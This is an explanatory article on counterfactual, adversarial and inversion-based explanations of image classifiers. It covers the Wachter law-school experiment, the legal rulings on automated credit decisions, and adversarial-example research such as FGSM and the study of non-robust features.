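# Counterfactual, adversarial and inversion-based explanations of image classifiers

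## Three questions to ask of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "tennis ball". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn millions of numerical weights from labelled examples. Nobody can tell why a network made a decision just by reading these weights. One way to investigate a trained network is to keep the weights fixed and have a second program alter a picture, step by step, until the network responds in a chosen way.

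Researchers run such searches with different aims. Some look for an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that a person would still give it the original label, but the network misclassifies it. Others want a counterfactual explanation, which shows a nearby input that the model would have classified differently. An explanation in the form of an edited picture is called a counterfactual image. Inversion starts with the network's internal activity or output and looks for an input that could have produced it. All of these searches use the same mathematics, and the disputes about them mostly concern how much the resulting pictures reveal about the network.

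### From pixels to a label

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes how a typical convolutional network of that period processed them. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. Every filter slides across the picture two pixels at a time, multiplying the pixel values beneath it by its weights and adding up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The layer then sets negative sums to zero, keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood (max pooling) and evens out the contrast. The output is 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers, each a rough map of where one pattern occurs.

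Each of the next four layers does much the same to the output of the previous layer, and their filters respond to increasingly complex arrangements. After the fifth layer, 9,216 numbers remain. The last layers are not arranged in a grid, and each of their units takes a weighted sum of everything in the previous layer. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation, or code, of the input.

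The final layer outputs one score, or logit, for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore raised the raw score when they generated pictures of what a network had learned about a class.

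The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. The network's label changes when an input crosses it. With only two classes, a single score is enough. It is positive for one label and negative for the other, and the boundary is where it equals zero.

### Searching with the weights held fixed

Raising one pixel value by a tiny amount changes the score slightly, and the ratio of the change in score to the change in pixel value measures how sensitive the score is to that value. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of these sensitivities, one for each of the image's 150,528 pixel values. A single backward pass through the network computes them all. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues instead kept the trained weights fixed and adjusted the image.

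The search program computes the gradient, moves the image a short way in the direction the gradient indicates, and repeats. Close to a given image, the score behaves almost like a weighted sum of pixel values, with the gradient as the weights. This approximation fails further away, so the program has to recompute the gradient after each step. The procedure does not depend on convolution and also works on transformers, the newer design behind many current image models.

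Looking for a nearby input also requires a way to measure distance. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes. Minimising L2 tends to spread a change over many pixels, while minimising L1 tends to concentrate it in a few.

Neither distance distinguishes a photograph from television static, and most lists of 150,528 numbers look like static. Realistic images occupy a small region of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how small. They estimated the number of independent directions in which images vary from how fast an image's neighbours accumulate with growing distance. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs,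 they estimated between 26 and 43 directions, depending on how many neighbours they counted. As a check, they generated artificial dog pictures with ten free settings, and the estimates came out near ten. They concede that the manifold idea is controversial and that nobody can be sure real photographs meet the method's assumptions. Even so, the gap between some forty directions and 150,528 is wide enough to explain why an unguided search so easily produces unrealistic images. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that unconstrained searches for images that excite a chosen unit produce pictures full of noise and meaningless fine patterns.

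### Faithful and plausible explanations

A local explanation covers the classifier's decision on one input. It describes how the classifier behaves near that input and may not hold for other images.

An explanation of any scope can be judged separately on plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result. The paper is about language software, but its definitions also apply to image classifiers. Its example is a program that learns to write justifications by imitating human ones. These justifications will sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they reflect the computation they are meant to justify.

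*On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong et al., 2020) gives the example of polar bears that always appear with snow or ice. A network trained on such pictures can learn to detect the snow. Snow would then be a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. An explanation that picked out the fur and muzzle would look right but be wrong about this network, so a faithful explanation would have to pick out the snow, however odd that seemed.

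Fan and colleagues also argue that explanations made after training are usually not completely faithful, since a perfectly accurate one would just reproduce the model. The argument holds for explanations that try to cover everything, but a narrow claim can still be exactly true. For example, anyone can test the claim that brightening one patch flips the label by brightening the patch and running the network. Broader claims about the reasons for a decision are harder to check, because researchers cannot observe those reasons directly and have to rely on indirect tests that may disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

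In work on counterfactual images, "plausible" has a more technical meaning. *CounterFlow* (2026), which presents a method for generating such images, requires the edited image to have more than a set minimum probability under the true distribution of the data. Nobody knows that distribution, so the method uses a generative model trained on examples instead. This requirement can exclude static, but it cannot guarantee that the explanation is faithful to the classifier, because a realistic edit may include details that don't affect its output.

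### One small classifier, three questions

The differences are easy to see in a classifier with two inputs. Suppose a picture has two pixels with brightness a and b, and its score is 2a + b − 4. A positive score means "yes" and a negative one means "no". The picture (1, 1) scores −1, so the answer is "no". The gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so an increase in a raises the score twice as much as the same increase in b.

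**Which small change flips the decision?** Under L2, the shortest way to the boundary runs along the gradient, and *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a formula for the change. It divides the score by the squared length of the gradient, here 4 + 1 = 5, multiplies the gradient by the result and reverses the sign. The change is (0.4, 0.2), and the nearest boundary point is (1.4, 1.2), about 0.45 away. Under L1, the shortest way is to change only a, because each unit of a changes the score by two points. That leads to (1.5, 1), at an L1 distance of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the L2 answer. In both cases, a slightly larger change crosses the boundary. A reader shown only the L1 answer might wrongly conclude that b plays no part in the decision, because the answer depends on which distance the person running the search chose.

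Real networks have curved boundaries, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply their formula to a straight-line approximation, adjust the image accordingly, and repeat until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, the L2 length of the changes they found averaged about 0.2 percent of the image's. One change switched the label from "whale" to "turtle", though the picture still showed a whale.

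**Which meaningful change flips it?** Answering this requires someone to decide what counts as meaningful, which cannot be determined from the score alone. Suppose that in every real two-pixel picture both pixels are equally bright. The data manifold is then the line a = b, and neither (1.4, 1.2) nor (1.5, 1) lies on it. The nearest boundary point on this line is (1.33, 1.33), about 0.47 from the start. It is slightly further away than the L2 answer, but the change can be described simply as making the picture a third brighter.

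Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, set out the usual requirements for counterfactuals of photographs. The prediction must change, the edit must be small, and the result must look realistic, or technically, lie within the data manifold. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes an 8, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) that of a face that begins to smile. The latter warns that a search without the realism requirement will produce an adversarial example instead. Researchers disagree about how to define this distinction formally.

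**What input could have produced this internal state?** Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked how far one can reconstruct an image from its code. The toy classifier's only code is its score. A score of −1 means that 2a + b = 3. Every point on this line, including (1, 1), (0, 3) and (1.5, 0), is a pre-image of the score, so the score alone cannot identify the picture that went in. Adding a crude image prior, the preference a = b, would recover (1, 1), but only because the prior supplies information that the score lost.

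Standard algebra gives the whole set as the shortest input with the right score, (1.2, 0.6), plus any multiple of (1, −2), because raising a by one and lowering b by two leaves the score unchanged. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It works back from the output, undoing one layer at a time and adding a random change that leaves that layer's output unchanged. For two transformers, it instead starts from a random image and adjusts it until the output matches.

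All the resulting images received a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit. Those from a one-layer network looked somewhat like digits, while those from deeper networks looked random. The same happened with a version of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, that classified 99.8 percent of its validation digits correctly. A network can therefore give a confident score to an image with no visible digit. However, because these images lie far from the data manifold, they do not show that the network does not use pen strokes when classifying real digits.

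### Two versions of the inversion view

If inversion returns a set, what does the set reveal? The literature contains a modest answer and an ambitious one.

The weak version is that inversion shows what information a layer keeps. Mahendran and Vedaldi take this position. They ask only what information the code retains, and contrast this with methods that study how a network arrives at its outputs. The layer has preserved whatever all the pre-images of a code have in common and discarded whatever varies among them. In the toy case, the score preserves the sum 2a + b but loses the position along the line.

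The strong claim for inversion is that it shows why the network decided as it did. The idea is older than modern image classifiers. *Inversion for explanation capability of neural networks and query-based learning*, a thesis from Texas Tech University, defines inversion as finding the set of inputs that produce a specific output, and proposes using it to derive comprehensible rules. Saad and Wunsch (2006), in *Neural network explanation using inversion*, used inversion in an algorithm that expresses a network's behaviour as rules with flat boundaries. Zeiler and Fergus described projecting activity back to pixels to show which pattern "originally caused" it. Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, trained an image generator to produce varied inputs for each of a classifier's labels, and presented the method as insight into how networks "arrive at their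 conclusions". Their experiments show the generated images but do not test which features the classifier relies on in real photographs.

There is a good case for the strong version when the network is small. Inverting the toy classifier for a score of zero yields the line 2a + b = 4, which is the decision rule. A single pre-image is much less informative. Someone given only (0, 3) as an explanation of the score −1 could easily conclude that b alone determined the score. Even the complete line 2a + b = 3 shows only the relative weight of the two pixels, not how far the input was from a different decision.

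An intermediate layer can keep information that the rest of the network never uses, so recovering a feature by inverting that layer doesn't show that the feature affects the decision. If the toy classifier had a third pixel, c, and a first layer that copied all three values, but its score were still 2a + b − 4, inverting the first layer would recover c perfectly even though c has no effect on any decision. Inversion can rule out some reasons for a decision, because if a layer erases the difference between two inputs, and everything passes through that layer, no later layer can respond to the difference. To show that a recovered feature is a reason for a decision, a researcher has to change the feature in the input and see whether the score changes.

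## Counterfactual explanations of a law-school grade predictor

Changing a feature and watching the score is easiest when the input is a row in a table, because each number already has a name, such as income or age. Early work on counterfactual explanations largely used data of this kind. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In its main example, an applicant learns that a lender refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have agreed at £45,000. This explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to reveal it.

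Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactual explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. They tried the idea on law students' records, and the results depend heavily on choices the person running the search has to make.

### The search

Write f for the trained model, x for a person's actual data, x′ for the altered data and y′ for the output wanted. The search solves this problem:

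minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the target output, and d is the distance between the altered data x′ and the real data. If x′ misses the target by any amount, the maximisation over λ can make the penalty arbitrarily large, so only altered data that hit the target can be a solution. A program cannot raise λ forever, so Wachter and colleagues solve for x′ at one value of λ, then raise λ and repeat until the output is close enough to the target.

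The two-pixel classifier from the previous section, for example, has a score of −1 at (1, 1). If the target is 0 and d is the squared L2 distance, the best x′ has a score of −1/(1 + 5λ), which is −0.17 for λ = 1, −0.02 for λ = 10 and −0.002 for λ = 100. With a low λ, the search returns a small change that falls short of the boundary.

A network's score can also rise and fall unevenly, so a search may get stuck at a point that is better than nearby points but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search several times from random values of x′ and keep the best result. The other end points can serve as alternative explanations. The researchers report that the choice of optimiser hardly matters, since any program that can train the model can also run the search.

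Incomes and ages have no common unit, so the distance formula needs a way to compare a change in one with a change in the other. Wachter and colleagues suggest an L1 distance that divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of how far each person's value lies from the feature's median. A change of a given size therefore adds less to the distance if the feature varies widely between people, and a few extreme cases have little influence on the scaling. Using L1 also tends to keep the explanation short, because few features change.

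### Five students, three distances

The model in the experiment predicts a student's average grade in the first year of law school from the student's earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. A predicted score of 0 is average. Fairness researchers often use this dataset because models trained on it become biased against black students.

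Wachter and colleagues describe a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units each and 941 weights. But with three inputs, two such layers give 521 weights (counting each unit's constant term), and three layers give 941. Either way, a student would learn nothing useful from a list of the weights.

Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for each of five students to get a predicted score of 0, the average. Students 1 and 2 started above average, so their counterfactuals describe weaker records, while the other three started below average. The table gives their results for three of the five students, each as GPA, LSAT and race.

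| Student | Distance | Race free to take any value | Race restricted to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1: 3.1, 39.0, white (score 0.17) | Plain L2 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 1.5, 38.4, 0 |
| | Scaled L2 | 3.0, 37.0, 0.2 | 3.0, 34.0, 0 |
| | L1 with MAD | 3.1, 35.0, 0.1 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 |
| Student 3: 3.3, 28.0, black (score −0.77) | Plain L2 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| | Scaled L2 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
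| | L1 with MAD | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |
| Student 5: 2.7, 18.3, white (score −0.57) | Plain L2 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |
| | Scaled L2 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 |
| | L1 with MAD | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

Race takes impossible values because the network can compute a score for a race of 0.3 or −1.0 as readily as for 0 or 1, and nothing in the objective rules those values out. Under plain L2, a one-unit change in race adds as much to the distance as a change of one grade point or one LSAT point, but it changes the network's score much more. Student 5 is already white (0), so the search lowers race to −1.0, which is as far from white as black (1) is, but in the opposite direction.

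Wachter and colleagues clamp race by running the search once with it fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the result nearer the original input. Capping race between 0 and 1 would remove the negative values but not the fractions.

Under plain L2, clamping shifts most of the change onto grades. Student 5 would need a GPA of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Student 1 reaches the average either with a GPA of 1.5 and an LSAT of 38.4 or with a GPA of 3.1 and an LSAT of 34.0, so one grade point affects the predicted score as much as nearly three LSAT points. The other students' figures give similar rates. Plain L2 therefore favors changing grades, because it ignores that they vary over a much narrower range than LSAT scores.

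The scaled L2 distance, which divides each squared change by the feature's standard deviation, gives a counterfactual that raises student 5's GPA from 2.7 to 2.9. The L1 distance with MAD leaves the GPA at 2.7 and changes only the LSAT score. The real calculation uses the whole dataset, but the five students' records are enough to show how this works. Among them, the MAD is 10.2 for the LSAT and 0.4 for GPA, so changing the GPA by a whole point adds as much to the distance as changing the LSAT by about 25 points. Yet it changes the predicted score only as much as two or three LSAT points do.

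In the same small sample, the distance formula is undefined for race. Three of the five students have a race value of 0, so the median and the MAD are both 0, and calculating the distance would require dividing by zero. Any feature for which more than half the people share one value needs a separate rule.

Student 5 could therefore be told that a GPA of 8.4 and an LSAT of 20.6 would have produced an average prediction, or that an LSAT of 34.9 would have done so with the same GPA. Both statements are true of the network, but only the second is useful to the student. This difference comes entirely from the choice of distance.

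### What the answers reveal about race

Students 3 and 4 are both black. With race clamped and the L1 distance, the explanation for student 3 is that an LSAT score of 33.5 and being white would have led to an average prediction. The explanation for student 4 is similar. Wachter and colleagues conclude that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. They add that this alone does not prove illegal discrimination, because there may be a legal justification for using race.

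Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the size of the effect. For the three white students, whose L1 counterfactuals change only the LSAT, each LSAT point adds about 0.034 to the predicted score. Student 3's increase from 28.0 to 33.5 therefore accounts for about 0.19 of the 0.77 that the student needs, and the change of race must account for the other 0.58. Student 4's figures also give 0.58 for the change of race. On this estimate, being black lowers a student's predicted score as much as scoring 17 points lower on the LSAT does.

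None of the white students' clamped explanations mentions race, although the same network produced their scores. Wachter and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this omission, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. Student 1's score, for example, must fall by 0.17 to reach the average. Changing the student's race would lower it by about 0.58, which is far too much, so the nearest change is a loss of five LSAT points. The explanation omits race even though race affects this student's score as much as anyone's.

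Student 2 is white, with a GPA of 3.7, an LSAT of 48.0 and a score of 0.54. Changing only the student's race should bring the prediction almost exactly to the average, and under plain L2 that is a move of little more than one unit. Yet the clamped result keeps the student white and lowers the GPA to −1.6, a move of more than five units. The search seems to have missed the nearest counterfactual, which would have been the only one to show a white student that race mattered.

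An auditor who read only the white students' explanations would therefore have no reason to suspect the model. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect statistical analysis of many decisions to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

### Following the advice

In a second experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network to predict diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They then searched for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, keeping every variable within its range in the training data. One woman would need a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3. Another would need a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. Both changes gave a score of 0.51, which was close enough to the target for the search to stop.

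The definition of a counterfactual that Wachter and colleagues use requires all other variables to stay constant, although changing a patient's insulin, for example, may also change other variables. They acknowledge that this treats the variables as independent, but argue that an accurate causal model of, say, pregnancies, age and body mass would be extremely hard to build and to explain to a lay person. They also point out that counterfactuals can help people check their records for mistakes, and that it is sensible to treat such mistakes as independent. This is a reasonable defence of using counterfactuals to find errors, but it does not help someone who wants to know what to do next.

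*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines what happens when people act on a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a model uses income and length of employment, and a rejected applicant learns that a higher income would have been enough. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, their length of employment resets, and the model may reject them again despite the higher salary. An applicant who waits for a raise in the same job gains on both features, and may need less extra income than the explanation stated. The explanation left out length of employment because it did not need to change, so the first applicant had no way of knowing that it mattered.

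Barocas and colleagues also object to scaling features by how much they vary in the training data. Based on one lender's data, $5,000 of income might count the same as a year in the same job, while a competitor's data might put the figure at $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects how much money, time or effort that person would need to make the change. The amount needed also differs between applicants. A lender could tailor its explanations by collecting information about applicants' health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues think this would be a disaster for privacy.

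Even an applicant who can make the change may not benefit. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed for five or more, so someone who goes past the recommended value could be rejected again. Lenders also retrain their models regularly, so a change that would have worked in January may fail in June. To deal with retraining, Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the stated changes would get the loan even if the model had since changed.

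Barocas and colleagues argue from hypothetical cases, so their paper establishes how the advice can fail but not how often it does.

### Many answers, and who chooses

A decision boundary usually contains many points at similar distances from a given person. Wachter and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a varied set of counterfactuals is more likely than a single one to include something the person can change.

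The organisation that made the decision normally chooses which counterfactuals to show. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender sets an interest rate as well as accepting or rejecting applicants. It could explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most, and the applicant might never learn that different changes would have qualified them for a cheaper one. Showing many more counterfactuals would limit this power, but would eventually reveal the model, which the lender wanted to keep secret.

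A counterfactual can also lie in a region where no real data support the model's decision. For example, a credit model might approve most people with high incomes and, by an accident of training, also approve a small, isolated pocket of low-income applicants with a combination of features that nobody in the training data had. For many rejected people, the nearest counterfactual could lie in that pocket. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) calls such counterfactuals unjustified. A justified counterfactual must be connected to a correctly classified training example by a continuous path along which the model's decision stays the same, and no such path leads out of the pocket.

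The paper's experiments showed that methods which explain a model after training risk producing unjustified counterfactuals. It concludes that no satisfactory method yet existed for keeping such explanations faithful to both the classifier and the real data. For now, it recommends using the training examples, which an outsider often cannot obtain. Its test is also weaker than it may look, because early results suggested that adversarial examples pass it.

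A developer can go further and train a model so that its counterfactuals mislead. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes an attack that exploits how a slight change in someone's data can send the search to a completely different answer. The developer trains the model together with a small, secret perturbation of the input. On ordinary records, the search finds counterfactuals that require about equally large changes from two groups of people, so an auditor sees nothing wrong. When members of the favoured group add the perturbation to their records, the search finds counterfactuals that require much smaller changes. In tests on loan and violent-crime data, the required changes for some subgroups shrank by a factor of up to 20.

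The attack worked against the search of Wachter and colleagues, a variant that changes fewer features, a method that steers towards typical examples, and DiCE, which returns several different counterfactuals at once. The counterfactuals these methods find may each change the model's decision, but the auditor wrongly assumes that the distance the search found is the shortest available and uses it to measure how fairly the model treats people.

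### Counterfactuals and the law

American lenders were explaining their decisions long before anyone proposed counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues describe how US credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, in practice no more than four. The official guidance suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. This method doesn't use the decision boundary, so a severe weakness that the applicant cannot fix might head the list of reasons but never appear in a counterfactual, which describes the easiest change. Barocas and colleagues worry that counterfactuals could thus hide a decision that depended largely on race.

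In Europe, the debate has centred on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this created no binding right to an explanation, but recommended that organisations provide counterfactuals anyway.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a broader view of the regulation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, which came from the administrative court in Vienna. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, rather than just hand over an algorithm, so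 that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

The court was more cautious about counterfactuals. According to the press release, it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, presents this as a required part of an explanation, but the court's wording allows counterfactuals without requiring them. A counterfactual would also not be sufficient in every case. Student 1's explanation gives only a different LSAT score, so it would not tell the student that the model had used race.

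Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its methods were a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

German courts have since had to apply these principles to SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) described four cases then before the Federal Court of Justice about whether, and in how much detail, SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at a person's score. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy that October. The court sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing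 and ruled that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, which a counterfactual that names one or two changes would not do.

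## Adversarial images and the features they expose

Anyone reading the law-school results can tell that the search failed, because a grade-point average of 8.4 is impossible. The failure is not visible in photographs, because the same kind of search, when run on pixels, usually ends at an image that looks identical to the original. A person comparing the two cannot find what changed the label.

### The smallest change that flips the label

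Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested something most researchers took for granted: a network that classifies a photograph correctly will also classify near-copies of it correctly. They picked an image x and a wrong label l, then looked for the smallest change r, by L2 length, that made the network label x + r as l. All pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they minimised

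c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss falls as the network gives l a higher probability. A large c favours small changes and a small c favours reaching the label, so the program tries several values to find the smallest change that works. Wachter and colleagues later used nearly the same objective for counterfactual explanations.

The search succeeded for every image and network tested. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, labelled a random selection of altered photographs "ostrich". The changes averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise causes far fewer errors. Handwritten digits with so much noise that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, while adversarial changes one-sixteenth as large caused every digit to be misclassified.

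Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images occupy tiny "pockets", which random sampling almost never hits but which lie close to nearly every image, much as there is a fraction close to every point on the number line. To test whether these pockets were accidents of one network's training, they split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained a network on each, and showed the second network images altered to fool the first. It misclassified 5.9 percent of them, compared with 2.4 percent of images with random noise of the same size. This transfer was weak, but when they enlarged the changes by more than half, the error rose to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for equally large noise. The two networks had no training images in common, so some of the vulnerability must come from the data or the way networks learn, rather than from one network's particular weights.

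### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial images because they behave too much like a simple weighted sum. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Suppose a classifier's score is linear, w·x + b, and an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε. This caps the L∞ distance, which measures closeness by the largest single change and is a third option beside L1 and L2. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. These changes all push the score up, so the total increase is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, the increase is εmn.

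For the two-pixel classifier with score 2a + b − 4, an ε of 0.007 raises the score by only 0.007 × 3 = 0.021. Suppose another classifier takes 150,528 values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01, and gives a photograph a score of −5. Its weights are much smaller, but the same ε raises the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. The score becomes 5.5, and the probability of "yes" goes from 0.7 percent to 99.6 percent. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.03.

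A deep network has no single list of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in their place. Write J(x, y) for the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the pixels. This takes one backward pass and no search at all.

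Their best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. They set ε to 0.007, about one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The altered image still looks like a panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence. On MNIST, with a larger and visible ε of 0.25, the method caused a deeper network to misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in the wrong answers.

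The success of a single straight step is the main evidence for the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account more directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of input space and bend at the borders between them. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region, but they did not. A line drawn in the FGSM direction also crossed more borders than one drawn in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. The result does rule out the literal version, though a score can still climb steadily across many borders. The larger gap in the linear account is that it shows how small changes add up but does not explain why training produces weights that let them.

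FGSM was fast enough to use during training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial digits, its error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86 and 91 percent. Adversarial training, now with stronger attacks, is still the usual way to make a classifier robust.

### What a perturbation explains

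A perturbation that flips a label shows a direction in which the network's score is sensitive, but not which human concept, if any, that direction represents.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, with an error of 1.6 percent. FGSM with an ε of 0.25 raised the error to 99 percent. The method is exact for a linear model, so the perturbation is given by the signs of the weights. Yet they say people would not readily see any connection between this perturbation and 3s and 7s. A better search would not have made the connection clearer, because this one had already found the optimal perturbation.

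In the panda example, the formula for the perturbation only pushes the image away from "panda". It has no term for gibbons, so there is no reason to expect faint traces of gibbon in the perturbation. GoogLeNet classified the perturbation by itself as "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2 percent confidence.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes adversarial directions that represent a small but highly predictive part of something visible, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, from those that represent a pattern in the dataset unrelated to anything a person would notice. The paper argues that many are of the first kind. Both could look like static in a perturbation, so we can't tell which one a network uses from the picture alone.

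### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether the patterns in perturbations help to classify ordinary photographs. In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define three kinds:

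- A useful feature agrees with the label on average: the mean of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ.
- A robust feature still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image: the mean of the lowest reachable y·f(x + δ) is at least some positive number γ.
- A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on unaltered images, but an attacker can make it point the wrong way on average.

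Suppose two features both have a mean agreement of 0.3, and a permitted change to the image can lower the first's agreement by up to 0.1 and the second's by up to 0.5. In the worst case, the first falls to 0.2 and the second to −0.2. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not favor the first feature over the second.

To test whether real datasets contain such non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost no other features could help predict the labels. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then chose a new class for each training image and altered the image until the network assigned it that class. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back whenever it exceeds a set distance from the original. The limit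 was an L2 distance of 0.5, or roughly two brightness steps per colour value. Finally, they replaced the correct label with the new one.

In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class at random. In the other, they gave every class the label of the next class on the list, so all the cats became "deer" and all the birds became "cat". To a person, either set would look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. They trained new networks from scratch on these sets and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad kinds of animal.

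| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The 43.7 percent is the more striking figure because the visible content of the training images was misleading. For example, the new network had been trained on cat shapes only under the label "deer", while the images labeled "cat" were birds with faint patterns added to make them score as cats. When the network was tested on an ordinary cat, the shape favored "deer" and only the faint patterns favored "cat". Across the test images, it gave the correct label 43.7 percent of the time and the label suggested by the shape 16.2 percent of the time.

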